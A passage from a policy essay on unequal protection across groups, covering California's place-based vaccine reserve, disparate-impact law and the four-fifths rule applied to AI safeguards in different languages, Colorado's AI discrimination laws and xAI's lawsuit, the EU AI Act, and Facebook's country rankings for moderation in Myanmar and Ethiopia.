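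Few people notice the difference, even when money is at stake. In *Reversing Reserves*, Pathak, Rees-Jones and Sönmez (2023) offered 1,013 Americans choices between pairs of reserve systems. Each participant belonged to the group the reserve was meant to help and stood to earn more by picking the system that gave them the better chance of admission. Misunderstanding was widespread, and the researchers concluded that it can lead people to support policies that serve their interests badly. An official who wants credit for a generous quota that gives the group little extra help can exploit this misunderstanding, and so could an AI company that announced a fixed share of its safety testing for low-resource languages.

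In March 2021, Washington, DC, divided its vaccine doses into six categories, according to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024). Half the doses were reserved for residents of prioritised ZIP codes and split among people aged 65 and over, younger adults with medical conditions, and eligible workers. The other half was split among the same three groups but open to residents of every ZIP code. A 70-year-old in a prioritised ZIP code therefore qualified under two categories, and the one the city counted her under affected how many doses were left for her neighbours.

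An over-and-above reserve also adds to the group's share of the open supply. *Do Black and Indigenous Communities Receive their Fair Share of Vaccines* (2020) gives an example in which disadvantaged areas would receive 30% of doses without a reserve. With a 20% reserve, they get the 20% plus 30% of the remaining 80%, or 44%. By the same arithmetic, the National Academies' proposal to reserve 10% was larger than it looks. If the most vulnerable quarter of areas had received a quarter of the open supply, the reserve would have raised their share to 32.5%, much closer to California's 40% than the 10% figure suggests. A 10% minimum guarantee would have added nothing, because those areas would already have received more than 10%.

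California gave each quarter of the ranking its own supply, so the order of allocation didn't matter as long as people got vaccinated near home. How much the 40% reserve added depends on the baseline. It was 13 percentage points above the bottom quarter's share of the population, and about 23 points above the roughly 17% of shots that, according to CJME, had gone to vulnerable areas before the policy.

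### What happened after March 2021

When the governor announced the policy on 4 March, California had given nearly 10 million doses, and 1.6 million had reached the bottom quarter. By the end of June, according to Kwan and colleagues' figures, the totals were about 41.6 million and 9 million. The bottom quarter received a little under 24% of the doses given in those four months, not the promised 40%. One likely reason is that the reserve mattered only while vaccine was scarce. Once anyone who wants a dose can get one, sending more to a clinic achieves little, and it can't make people turn up. The most advantaged quarter had the highest monthly vaccination rate until June, when the bottom quarter overtook it.

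The main evidence for the policy's effect on illness is an evaluation by Christopher Hoover and colleagues in Health Affairs (2024), which compared what happened in the favoured ZIP codes with an estimate of what would have happened there without the policy. Kwan and colleagues report that the policy averted 160,892 cases, 10,248 hospital admissions and 679 deaths in the bottom quarter over eight months. The result held up under checks on the choice of model, whether the favoured areas were comparable with the others, and immunity from earlier infections. Hoover works for the state health department, which ran the policy, and is also one of Kwan's co-authors.

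Those figures cover only the people who benefited. The extra doses would otherwise have gone to other Californians, some of whom presumably fell ill while they waited. If a dose prevented deaths in proportion to the local death rate, the same doses would have prevented about 380 deaths elsewhere, so the policy would have saved roughly 300 lives on balance. This estimate is crude because it ignores age and the spread of the virus between areas, but it is a better guide than 679 to the reserve's effect on the whole state.

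The gap between rich and poor areas also shrank for reasons unrelated to the reserve. In June 2020 the death rate in the bottom quarter was five times that in the top quarter. By January 2021, two months before the policy began, it was 2.8 times as high. A study of 81 Los Angeles communities, described in The Microbiologist, found more cases in poorer communities during the surges of July 2020 and January 2021 but no such gap in September 2021, even though fewer people in the poorer communities had been vaccinated. The reserve may have contributed, but so may immunity from earlier infections in poorer communities, and narrowing the gap through infection is not a public health success.

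Large differences in vaccination remained. *Improving COVID Vaccine Equity in California* (2021), from the non-partisan research institute PPIC, found that about 80% of eligible Californians had received at least one dose by October, but rates were lower in mainly Latino neighbourhoods and among people on Medi-Cal, the state's health insurance for those on low incomes.

### Poor people in rich areas, and the reverse

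A ranking of places overlooks anyone whose circumstances differ from their neighbours'. The ACLU of Northern California, a civil liberties group, warned that small underserved neighbourhoods were missing out because they lay inside better-off ZIP codes, and that more than 2 million people might not benefit from the extra supply. The state had made this problem worse. PHI, the institute behind the Healthy Places Index, notes that the index normally ranks census tracts, but that California applied it to whole ZIP codes for vaccines. Using smaller areas would have identified more of these neighbourhoods, though Kwan and colleagues point out that even a tract can hide a few struggling streets beside affluent ones. No index of places can identify a poor household on a rich street, so officials would have needed to ask people about their income, which would have added paperwork and delay.

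The opposite error is that better-off people take doses meant for others. Shortly before the 40% policy, California set aside appointments at two mass vaccination sites and gave access codes to community groups in Black and Latino areas. The codes soon spread among wealthier people who worked from home, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *The case of the misused vaccine access codes* (2021). One woman received three codes from different people within a few days. Many of these wealthier people seem not to have known they were taking someone else's place, because the booking website did not explain what the codes were for.

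The state cancelled every appointment made with a leaked code and gave the non-profit a new code, according to ABC7's *California officials explain how COVID-19 vaccine codes were shared, misused*. Some of the intended recipients presumably lost their appointments too. Checking addresses would have been a better safeguard against this leak, but Parker, Persad and Peek (2021) saw a more general problem. In *Fair Allocation at COVID-19 Mass Vaccination Sites*, they argued that putting a site in a poor area does not make it fair if the rules on eligibility and booking still favour people with time and a good internet connection. A reserve therefore has to govern who gets the appointments as well as where the vaccine goes.

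### Speed, and cases outside the high-risk group

Sorting people takes time, and delay during an epidemic leads to more deaths. The National Academies committee recommended dividing vaccine among states by population because working out a tailored share for each would take too long, and it warned that the allocation process must not slow vaccination. Some people wanted an even simpler rule based on age alone, which is easy to check and predicts deaths very well. *Place-Based Vaccine Distribution*, a brief by UCSF epidemiologists, calculated that people aged 65 and over made up 73% of California's Covid-19 deaths up to November 2020, excluding health workers and nursing home residents.

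The brief nevertheless argued for combining age with place. Among white Californians, 88% of deaths were at 65 or over, compared with 62% among Latinos, who accounted for more than two-thirds of all deaths under 65. An age rule would have left most of those younger people waiting. The brief also argued that prioritising by place need not be slower than prioritising by age, since an address is as easy to check as a date of birth, and that vaccinating whole households together could be quicker.

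A head start can also be very short. In early 2021 a hospital group in Boston sent invitations first to patients of two clinics in vulnerable neighbourhoods, up to a day later to patients from other vulnerable communities, and up to a day after that to everyone else. *Prioritized Access to COVID-19 Vaccines Among Vulnerable Communities Increases Vaccination Rates* (Fernandez, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) compared the first two groups and found that the earlier invitation raised vaccination. It is harder to tell whether California's much larger reserve slowed its programme. Weekly doses peaked in late March and April, after the reserve began, but supply was growing then, and the peak might have been higher without the reserve.

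Geoffrey Rose, a British epidemiologist, made the general point that a large number of people at low risk can produce more cases than a small number at high risk, so a programme confined to the high-risk group may miss most of the harm. In the six-unit example, Group A has the lowest rate of harm but the largest number of harms. Similarly, California's bottom quarter of neighbourhoods had the highest death rate, but 63% of the deaths happened elsewhere. A perfect vaccine reserved for that quarter could have prevented those other deaths only by slowing the spread of the virus.

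How far Rose's point applies depends on how concentrated the risk is. People aged 65 and over were about 13% of Californians and, according to the UCSF figures, died at roughly 18 times the rate of everyone younger. The death rate in disadvantaged neighbourhoods was only 1.8 times that of other places. A programme only for older people would therefore have reached most of those who were going to die, unlike one only for poor neighbourhoods. California offered vaccine to older people and those with certain medical conditions in its earlier phases, and added the neighbourhood reserve when it opened vaccination to the general population.

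Rose's point is also a stronger objection to excluding people at low risk than to giving extra to people at high risk. California kept 60% of its supply for the other three quarters of the ranking, which is close to what public health specialists call proportionate universalism, a service for everyone that grows more intensive with disadvantage. The objection is stronger when the choice is between a targeted measure and one that lowers everybody's risk. Better ventilation in every workplace, for instance, protects people in both rich and poor areas without anyone having to rank them first.

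## Colorado's AI discrimination law and the equal protection challenge

In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled that an employer's rule can be discriminatory even if it applies to everyone. Until the Civil Rights Act took effect in 1965, Black workers at a Duke Power plant in North Carolina could work only in the labour department, where the highest-paid job paid less than the lowest-paid job in any other department. The company then opened its better departments to new recruits of any race who had a high-school diploma and passed two aptitude tests. But 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In another case, federal officials had found that 58% of white candidates passed a set of tests that included these two, compared with 6% of Black candidates. White employees hired before the requirement were doing the same jobs well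 without diplomas.

The Court ruled unanimously against the company. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the Act prohibited practices "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", whatever the employer intended, unless they were a business necessity. Lawyers call it disparate impact when a rule is neutral in its wording but burdens one group more than another. In 1991 Congress wrote the doctrine into the Civil Rights Act. A worker has to show that a particular practice causes a disparity, and the employer can defend the practice as job-related and necessary. The worker can still win by identifying a less harmful alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

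Under the Act, an employer that applies equal rules can therefore still be liable, but it doesn't have to produce equal results if it can justify the gap. The doctrine comes from legislation, not the Constitution. Colorado's opponents rely on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Court held that this guarantee and the similar duty on the federal government forbid only intentional discrimination.

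### The four-fifths rule applied to safeguards

In 1978 four federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for spotting disparate impact in hiring. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's, the agencies generally regard the gap as evidence of adverse impact. The rule is only a first screen. A smaller gap can count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if very few people applied.

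The rule works much less well for safeguards, which are supposed to succeed almost every time. The first three rows of this table use invented figures, and the last uses the test results cited in *Griggs*.

| Case | Success in group A | Success in group B | Ratio of success rates | Failure rate in B as a multiple of A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard 1 | 98% | 90% | 0.92 | 5 |
| Safeguard 2 | 98% | 79% | 0.81 | 10.5 |
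| Safeguard 3 | 99.9% | 80% | 0.80 | 200 |
| Tests cited in *Griggs* | 58% | 6% | 0.10 | 2.2 |

All three safeguards pass, although the third fails people in group B 200 times as often as people in group A. The better a safeguard works for group A, the larger the ratio between the two groups' failure rates can be before the rule flags it. Comparing failure rates instead would flag all three, but it would also flag a safeguard that failed 0.1% of the time in one language and 0.2% in another, a difference of one case in a thousand. A developer needs to look at both the ratio of the failure rates and the difference between them.

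The result also depends on what the developer counts. The invented filter described earlier caught 80 of every 100 harmful answers in language A and 40 in language B, a ratio of 0.5, so it fails. If the developer instead counts conversations that contained no harmful answer, the totals are 99,980 of 100,000 in A and 99,940 of 100,000 in B. That ratio is 0.9996, so the filter passes. A company that wanted to pass could report the second figure without stating anything false.

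### Colorado's 2024 law

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied disparate impact to AI. It defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of a protected characteristic, such as race, sex, age, disability or limited proficiency in English. The law covered "high-risk" systems, which made, or were a substantial factor in making, important decisions about education, jobs, loans, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services.

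Developers of these systems, and the businesses that used them, had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A company that met the law's detailed requirements would be presumed to have taken that care unless the state could show otherwise. Developers had to document how they tested for discrimination and what they did about it. A developer that learned its system had probably caused discrimination had 90 days to tell the state attorney general and its known business customers. Most businesses that used a system had to assess its impact every year.

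This law would have covered few of the safeguards in a general chatbot. It excluded systems that answer questions or make referrals in ordinary language, if they had a policy against discriminatory or harmful content and were not a substantial factor in one of the listed decisions. It would not have protected a Twi speaker who got a worse answer about suicide than an English speaker, though it might have given some protection to a tenant if a landlord's system misread her rental application because her English was poor.

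The law never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 while expressing reservations, and the legislature later moved its start date from February to June 2026. Even Phil Weiser, the attorney general who would have enforced it, called it "really problematic" in August 2025, a remark that the company suing him used to support its case.

### The lawsuit and the replacement law

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Weiser in federal court on 9 April 2026. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that Grok counted as high-risk because customers can use it to screen CVs or process mortgage applications. The company claimed that the law would force it to change what Grok says on subjects such as racial justice, in breach of its right to free speech. It also objected that the law was too vague, regulated activity outside Colorado, and violated equal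 protection by permitting discrimination intended to increase diversity.

The federal government had already singled out the law in a December 2025 executive order, which also set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). On 24 April the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on xAI's side. The judge allowed this the same day, because federal law gives the government a right to intervene in equal protection cases that the US attorney general certifies as important.

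Three days later, with both sides' agreement, the court barred Weiser from starting any investigation or enforcement over violations that occur up to 14 days after it rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The order, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, covers the 2024 law and any replacement passed in the same legislative session, and its wording is not limited to xAI.

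Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, on 14 May. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the requirements it dropped include the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments. Under the new law, a business must give notice when it uses automated technology that materially influences an important decision. If the decision goes against someone, the business has 30 days to explain the technology's part in it. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The notices must be reasonably accessible to people with limited English.

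The new law therefore relies much more on individual complaints. A Spanish speaker who is refused a flat can find out that software scored her application, but not that it rejects Spanish speakers three times as often as everyone else, which she would need to know to suspect disparate impact. Developers and users of the technology can still be liable under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws, in proportion to their fault, but the new law doesn't require either to look for such patterns. The legislature expected enforcement to need an extra 0.4 of a full-time post in the first year.

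Chatbot safeguards are even more clearly outside this law than they were outside the old one. It excludes content moderation, and chatbots that are not meant for important decisions and whose terms forbid that use. A separate 2026 Colorado act covers chatbots. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* describes its requirements, which include estimating users' ages, protecting minors and having a procedure for suicide and self-harm. Operators must also report annually on how well their safeguards work, using any further measures the attorney general thinks necessary. The power to add measures looks broad enough to make operators report results by language, which would be more useful to the Twi speaker than anything in the two discrimination laws.

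By mid-November 2026 the court had not ruled on any of the constitutional claims. The attorney general published draft rules for the new law in August, held a hearing on 26 October and must adopt final rules before the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. xAI must request an injunction within 28 days of their adoption, which means by 28 January at the latest if the attorney general meets his deadline. It would presumably also have to rewrite its complaint, which attacks a law that Colorado has repealed. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that the old law was never implemented.

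In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that businesses get at least twelve months after the final rules. He also objected that Weiser's promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" would not be binding. EPIC, a privacy group, testified at the hearing and joined two consumer groups in asking for stronger rules.

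### The Justice Department's two arguments

The Justice Department first argued that Colorado was compelling companies to discriminate. Under the Equal Protection Clause, a state needs an exceptionally strong justification to classify people by race or make others do so. The 2024 law did not openly require this. But the department argued that AI systems will inevitably produce different results for different groups, and that a company facing liability for those differences will adjust its system until they disappear. In the complaint's words, "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". Where places are limited, as in hiring or university admissions, adjusting a system to help one group means turning away members of another.

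Supreme Court decisions give this argument some support. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because Black candidates passed at little more than half the rate of white candidates, well below four-fifths. The Court held, by five votes to four, that this discriminated against the candidates who had done well, because the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. Justice Antonin Scalia added that the Court would eventually have to decide whether disparate-impact law was constitutional, because it pushes employers to make decisions by race. In 2023 the Court ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, partly because giving a place to one applicant denies it to another.

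Colorado's best reply is that its 2024 law made companies liable only for failing to take reasonable care against "unlawful" differences in outcomes, and under ordinary disparate-impact law a justified difference is lawful. In *Texas v. Inclusive Communities* (2015), a housing case, the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims but said that claimants must identify a policy that causes the gap, because statistics alone are not enough. It also said that courts must not impose racial quotas as a remedy. If Colorado's courts had read the state's law in the same way, much of the government's first argument would not have applied to it.

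The law never said what made an impact unlawful, which weakens this reply. If "unlawful" meant illegal under some other statute, the law created a duty of care but banned little that wasn't already illegal, and including limited English on the list may have achieved little. If it meant something wider, companies could not know which gaps between groups they had to remove, and a cautious company might have removed them all. The government's prediction about what companies would do is therefore plausible for at least some of them.

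But that does not make the whole doctrine unconstitutional. Congress faced a similar problem in 1991, after public employment agencies had adjusted aptitude scores by race. It banned employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and in the same act it wrote disparate impact into the statute. Congress evidently thought it could ban the worst response to the pressure and still keep the protection. If the government's argument in its most general form defeats Colorado's law, it also threatens that federal act, and the Supreme Court has so far declined to take that step.

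The second argument is that Colorado was authorising discrimination. The 2024 definition excluded any use of AI for the sole purpose of "expanding an applicant, customer, or participant pool to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The Justice Department called this a carve-out for discriminatory algorithms. In the opening summary of its complaint, xAI quotes the words about diversity and historical discrimination but omits those about expanding a pool. The omitted words matter because an employer who advertises in Spanish as well as English expands the applicant pool without turning anyone away. Colorado could also point out that the exemption applied only to its own AI law, and that federal law would still have forbidden the employer to choose among the applicants by race.

 

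Even so, an exemption of this kind is hard to defend. The term "participant pool" is vague, and where a programme has few places, adding some people to increase diversity can mean excluding others because of their race. The Supreme Court has also repeatedly held that remedying discrimination in society at large is too open-ended an aim to justify racial preferences. The second argument was therefore the stronger one against the text of the 2024 law, but it was also easier to resolve, because the legislature only had to delete a clause. The replacement law has neither this exemption nor the duty of care at issue in the first argument.

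### Measuring a gap, repairing a defect and setting separate rules

The dispute conflates three ways a developer might respond to unequal protection: measuring how well a system works for each group, repairing a defect that hurts one group most, and applying different rules to different groups.

Measuring a system's failures does not change how it treats anyone. A developer that runs the same 500 test conversations in English and Burmese and counts the failures has not favoured either group, and the 2024 law expressly exempted self-testing from its definition of discrimination. In its complaint, the government objects to monitoring only as the first step towards demographic calibration. A more practical worry is that a company that measures a gap creates evidence against itself. Colorado's duty to report probable discrimination within 90 days would have increased that risk, although a company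 that avoided testing would have struggled to show reasonable care.

Repairing a defect can mean retraining a self-harm classifier on more Burmese text so that it misses fewer dangerous messages, while English speakers keep the protection they had. In hiring, a repair can also change who gets a job. Suppose two groups send in equal numbers of applications for 100 jobs, and a system that misreads one group's CVs gives them 30 jobs and the other group 70. If a version that reads every CV correctly splits the jobs 45 to 55, 15 people in the second group lose jobs they would have got. However, those jobs go to better-qualified applicants, and the new system judges everyone by the same standard. The first argument applies to this kind of repair only if noticing a racial gap is enough to make whatever a company does about it legally suspect. *Ricci* suggests otherwise, since the Court accepted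 that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair chance.

If the company instead kept the faulty system and added points to every application from the first group, it might reach the same 45 to 55 split, but by using a separate rule for that group. Both of the government's arguments are strongest in this case. Federal employment law already forbids adding points by race in hiring.

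Language is a harder case because treating people alike can require separate rules. Suppose half of the English messages that a classifier scores at 0.7 are dangerous, but so are half of the Burmese messages it scores at 0.5. A single threshold of 0.7 would let through Burmese messages that are as likely to be dangerous as English ones it blocks. Thresholds of 0.7 for English and 0.5 for Burmese would apply the same standard of danger to both, though other measures of fairness might still be unequal. Courts do not usually treat language as equivalent to race, but in *Hernandez v. New York* (1991) several justices warned that it might stand in for race in some communities. A developer has a stronger legal position if it sets the threshold by the language of the message and can show the error rates that led it to do so than if it guesses the user's ethnicity.

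Courts scrutinise distinctions by sex less strictly than those by race, and usually accept distinctions by age or disability if they have a rational basis. The constitutional argument is therefore unlikely to defeat a state law that requires extra protection for children. The Equal Protection Clause also binds only governments, so it would not apply if xAI chose to spend more on safety in Spanish than in English. Civil rights statutes might apply, however, if the company treated customers differently by race.

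### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The Colorado case is part of a wider change in federal policy. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and tells agencies to make enforcing such liability a low priority. That September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles workers' complaints, told its staff to close pending disparate-impact cases by the end of the month. In December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact regulations for programmes it funds.

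Those regulations mattered particularly for language. In *Lau v. Nichols* (1974), San Francisco's schools were teaching about 1,800 Chinese-speaking pupils in English without extra help. The Supreme Court held that giving them the same teachers and textbooks as everyone else was not equal treatment, because they could not understand the lessons. It relied on a ban on discrimination in federally funded programmes and the regulations that applied it. Martha Sandoval later challenged Alabama's English-only driving test, but the Court decided in 2001 that private citizens could not sue under the disparate-impact regulations. Only the government could enforce them, so people like Sandoval have very little legal recourse if it stops doing so.

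Employment is different because an executive order cannot repeal an act of Congress, and workers can still bring disparate-impact cases themselves. One of them, Derek Mobley, claims that Workday's screening software disadvantages applicants over 40, and in May 2025 a federal judge let him pursue the claim on behalf of other applicants. States can also keep their own rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups.

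Federal pressure on the states has continued even after Colorado repealed its ban on algorithmic discrimination. In July, two months after the repeal, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that a federal proposal against state AI laws specifically mentioned the ban.

### Vulnerability in the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that exploit a person's or group's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban took effect in February 2025, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

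Because an effect is enough, a regulator does not have to prove that the company meant to exploit anyone. But the ban is aimed at systems that take advantage of people, such as one that targets predatory loans at people in financial trouble, and it probably does not cover a safeguard that merely works badly. Language is not on the list either. The Act's preamble gives people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities as examples of a specific social or economic situation. Some speakers of neglected languages may therefore qualify, but not because of their language.

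Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. They must consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 and, where appropriate, other vulnerable groups. The Act also lets providers process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, when they need it to detect and correct bias. American companies may be afraid to measure bias this way.

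The high-risk category covers uses such as hiring, education and credit, much as Colorado's did, and leaves out most general conversation with a chatbot. The Act's duties for these uses were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest. Article 9 does not define acceptable risk numerically or require it to be the same for every group. A provider could therefore consider vulnerable users carefully, leave them with five times everyone else's risk, and argue that the remaining risk was acceptable.

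## Facebook's ranking of countries for moderation

Facebook ranked countries to decide how to divide its moderation among them, since no law set the division. Moderation means finding posts that break a platform's rules and removing them or limiting their spread. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at the company (renamed Meta that October), gave American regulators thousands of pages of internal documents, some of which describe the rankings. A group of news organisations obtained the redacted copies that her lawyers sent to Congress. Haugen was trying to show that the company had misled the public, so the documents she chose probably show it at its worst.

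### Election tiers and at-risk countries

At the end of 2019, Facebook sorted the world's countries into four tiers for protection around elections. Platformer's *The tier list* describes what each tier received.

| Tier | Countries | Protection around elections |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Brazil, India, United States | "War rooms" that monitored the network continuously, dashboards to analyse activity, alerts to local election officials |
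| One | Germany, Indonesia, Iran, Israel, Italy | Much the same, with fewer resources for enforcing the rules and for alerts outside the election period |
| Two | 22 others | No war rooms |
| Three | Everywhere else | Review of election material only if moderators escalated it |

Facebook kept a separate list of at-risk countries, where it feared posts could lead to violence. Writing for the company, Sissons and Isaac (2021) explained in *Our Approach to Maintaining a Safe Online Environment in Countries at Risk* that Facebook revised the list every six months. It considered long-term conditions such as social tension, how central its apps were to life in the country, and current events such as elections or atrocities.

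A country could rank high on one list and low on the other. McNeil and Milko reported for the Associated Press that Facebook classed Myanmar as a "Tier 1" at-risk country and treated Burmese as a priority language. But Myanmar, which was due to vote in 2020, was in neither of the top two election tiers. BSR, a non-profit that advises companies on human rights, had already warned Facebook that it expected the election to be a flashpoint for hate speech and incitement. The warning was in its *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), which Facebook had commissioned.

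Platformer reported that by December 2020 Facebook had placed language experts in six of ten tier-one countries and in none of the tier-two countries. These figures presumably refer to the at-risk list, because Facebook's election list, which had similar tier names, had only five countries in tier one.

### Gaps in the highest-ranked countries

A high rank often brought little protection. Facebook had no misinformation classifiers for Myanmar, Pakistan or Ethiopia, although it had put all three in its highest-risk group in 2020. It also had no hate speech classifier for Ethiopia. India was in the top election tier, but an undated internal study of a Hindu nationalist organisation found that Facebook never flagged much of the group's inflammatory content because it lacked Hindi and Bengali classifiers.

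In May 2020 a Facebook employee noted that a hate-speech classifier available for Myanmar was neither in use nor maintained. An internal audit the next month put the company's "integrity coverage" in Myanmar below 55%, and Ethiopia's was lower.

Facebook's public statistics did not show how much hate speech it missed. The company often reported that its systems, rather than user complaints, had first found about 95% of the hate speech it removed. Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part III* compares this figure with an internal estimate that Facebook removed less than 5% of all hate speech on the platform. If users post 10,000 hateful messages and the company removes 500, 475 of which its systems found first, it can truthfully announce a rate of 95% while 9,500 messages stay up. According to another internal document, Facebook acted on 0.23% of the hate speech in Afghanistan.

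### Why a classifier took a year

According to an internal note on at-risk countries, building hate-speech classifiers and improving enforcement typically took a year after a country became a priority. Kissane quotes a memo describing the usual method. The company collected 100,000 posts, paid people to label each one as hateful or not, and trained a classifier on the labels until it was accurate enough to delete posts automatically. The method requires people who can read the language and recognise its slurs. In Myanmar, engineers had to teach the system slang words for Muslims and Rohingya, the mainly Muslim minority that the army drove out in 2017. For Afghanistan, the company did not even have a list of slurs.

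A year is too long to wait for a classifier in many emergencies. The Myanmar army's campaign against the Rohingya began in August 2017, and more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh that year, according to Fortune (2022). If Facebook had made Burmese a priority on the first day of the campaign, the classifier would not have been ready until August 2018. Reviewing priorities every six months can add to the delay if a crisis begins just after a review.

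Something similar happened in Ethiopia. The digital rights group Access Now wrote to Facebook in July 2020 about its shortcomings there, and Media Matters reports that the company took nearly four months to reply. By then war was breaking out in the northern region of Tigray. About a year later, Meta's *An Update on Our Longstanding Work to Protect People in Ethiopia* (2021) announced that the company could automatically detect hate speech in Amharic and Oromo. For Tigrinya, the main language of Tigray, it mentioned only the ability to review posts.

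In the internal note, Facebook employees proposed building classifiers for countries with continuing violence and using rapid-response tools where violence was likely to be temporary. This division is sensible if someone can tell at the start whether the violence will last. Protection that doesn't depend on language may be a better answer. McNeil and Milko describe a tool that favoured posts shared by a user's direct contacts over posts that had passed through long chains of sharing. According to an internal report from 2020, it reduced viral inflammatory content by 25% and misinformation in photos by 48.5%, without needing to identify what any post said. Such tools still need local testing, because reducing the reach of repeat offenders worked well in Ethiopia but poorly in Myanmar, and the company's engineers did not know why.

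### Severity under the UN Guiding Principles

Miranda Sissons, Facebook's director of human rights policy, told Platformer that dividing resources this way followed the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a standard of conduct for companies that is separate from their legal duties. She added that the United Nations has only six official languages, while Facebook had native speakers moderating posts in more than 70.

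In the United Nations text, a company judges the severity of a harm by its scale, its scope and whether anyone can put it right. BSR explains scale as how serious the harm is for the victim and scope as how many people it could affect. Under Principle 24, a company that can't deal with every harm at once should start with those that are most severe, or that delay would make irreversible. Preventing killings therefore comes first, because nobody can undo them. Platformer's summary gives the last factor as whether the company can design an effective remedy, which might wrongly suggest that harms without a remedy get lower priority.

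Sissons was therefore right that the principles allow a company to rank countries. A company does not have to spend equally on every country or reduce risk to the same level in each. Under the principles, it should still address all the harms it is involved in, so it may use a ranking to decide what to work on first, but not to leave the lowest tier without protection. They also call for companies to assess risks before entering a market and when social tensions rise, which is earlier than Facebook acted in Myanmar.

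It is harder to show that the company's rankings followed severity. The at-risk list's stated criteria did reflect it, as they included atrocities and a country's dependence on Facebook. The top election tier is also defensible, because Brazil, India and the United States have very large populations and the number of people affected counts towards severity. But Germany and Italy ranked above Myanmar and Ethiopia, where a disputed election was much more likely to end in killing. Myanmar and Ethiopia were both on the at-risk list, but this had not given either country a working set of classifiers.

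Market size can mean market share or revenue. BSR advised Facebook to consider its market share, the severity of the risks and its own leverage when deciding where to hire local experts. A high market share means that people depend heavily on the platform, as in Myanmar, where most users had no other experience of the internet. Market share is a poor guide to how much money the company makes in a country, and the principles give no reason to consider revenue.

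Facebook directed 84% of its effort against misinformation to the United States, according to a 2020 document described in The Washington Post's *A whistleblower's power*. Kissane, citing another of Haugen's disclosures, puts the US share of the budget at 87%, though the country had only about 10% of Facebook's users. On those figures, the company spent between 47 and 60 times as much on each American user as on each user elsewhere. Some of the American work presumably helped English speakers in other countries, and the company said the budget figure left out the outside fact-checkers it paid, most of whom worked abroad. Even so, misinformation is unlikely to have been dozens of times more dangerous to an American than to an Ethiopian in 2020.

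Politics also affected moderation. According to the internal study of the Hindu nationalist group, which has ties to India's governing party, staff had not proposed designating the group as a dangerous organisation "given political sensitivities". Sophie Zhang, a data scientist who looked for networks of fake accounts, learned in 2019 that the company's threat intelligence team would prioritise only networks that affected the United States and Western Europe or that came from foreign adversaries such as Russia and Iran. Guy Rosen, the vice-president in charge of this work, told her he agreed with those priorities and wished resources were unlimited. The company had almost $55 billion in cash at the time. Rosen later said that Zhang had mostly found fake likes, which were not among the most urgent harms. Severity may justify giving fake likes low priority, but it does not explain why the team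 set priorities by region.

Outsiders could not check the ranking because the company did not publish its scores. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, looked at the list of at-risk countries in a case about moderation in conflict zones. It said Meta had not provided enough information to judge whether the process was fair or effective.

### What investigators found in Myanmar and Ethiopia

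In March 2018, the chairman of a UN fact-finding mission told reporters that social media had played a "determining role" in Myanmar, according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018). The mission was more careful in its written report later that year. It called Facebook a useful instrument for people spreading hate and the company's response "slow and ineffective", but said that the extent to which posts had led to violence still needed to be examined. It also regretted that Facebook could not provide country-level figures on hate speech.

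BSR similarly found that people had used Facebook to incite violence, but that the relationship between posts and offline harm was "not fully understood". It warned that overestimating Facebook's role could distract attention from the army and the government. Facebook paid for the assessment, but BSR kept editorial control. When it published the assessment, Facebook (2018) accepted that it had not done enough before that year to stop people using the platform to incite violence.

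*Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), by the UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, later made it much clearer who had spread the hatred. It examines 43 pages from the second half of 2017. Many appeared to be about celebrities or popular culture, but the army was secretly running them as a network. The pages carried 10,485 items of hate speech, according to Prothom Alo's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech*. The campaign continued while soldiers were burning Rohingya villages (Dawn, 2024). The army therefore used Facebook as part of its operation, but it might have carried out the same attacks without it.

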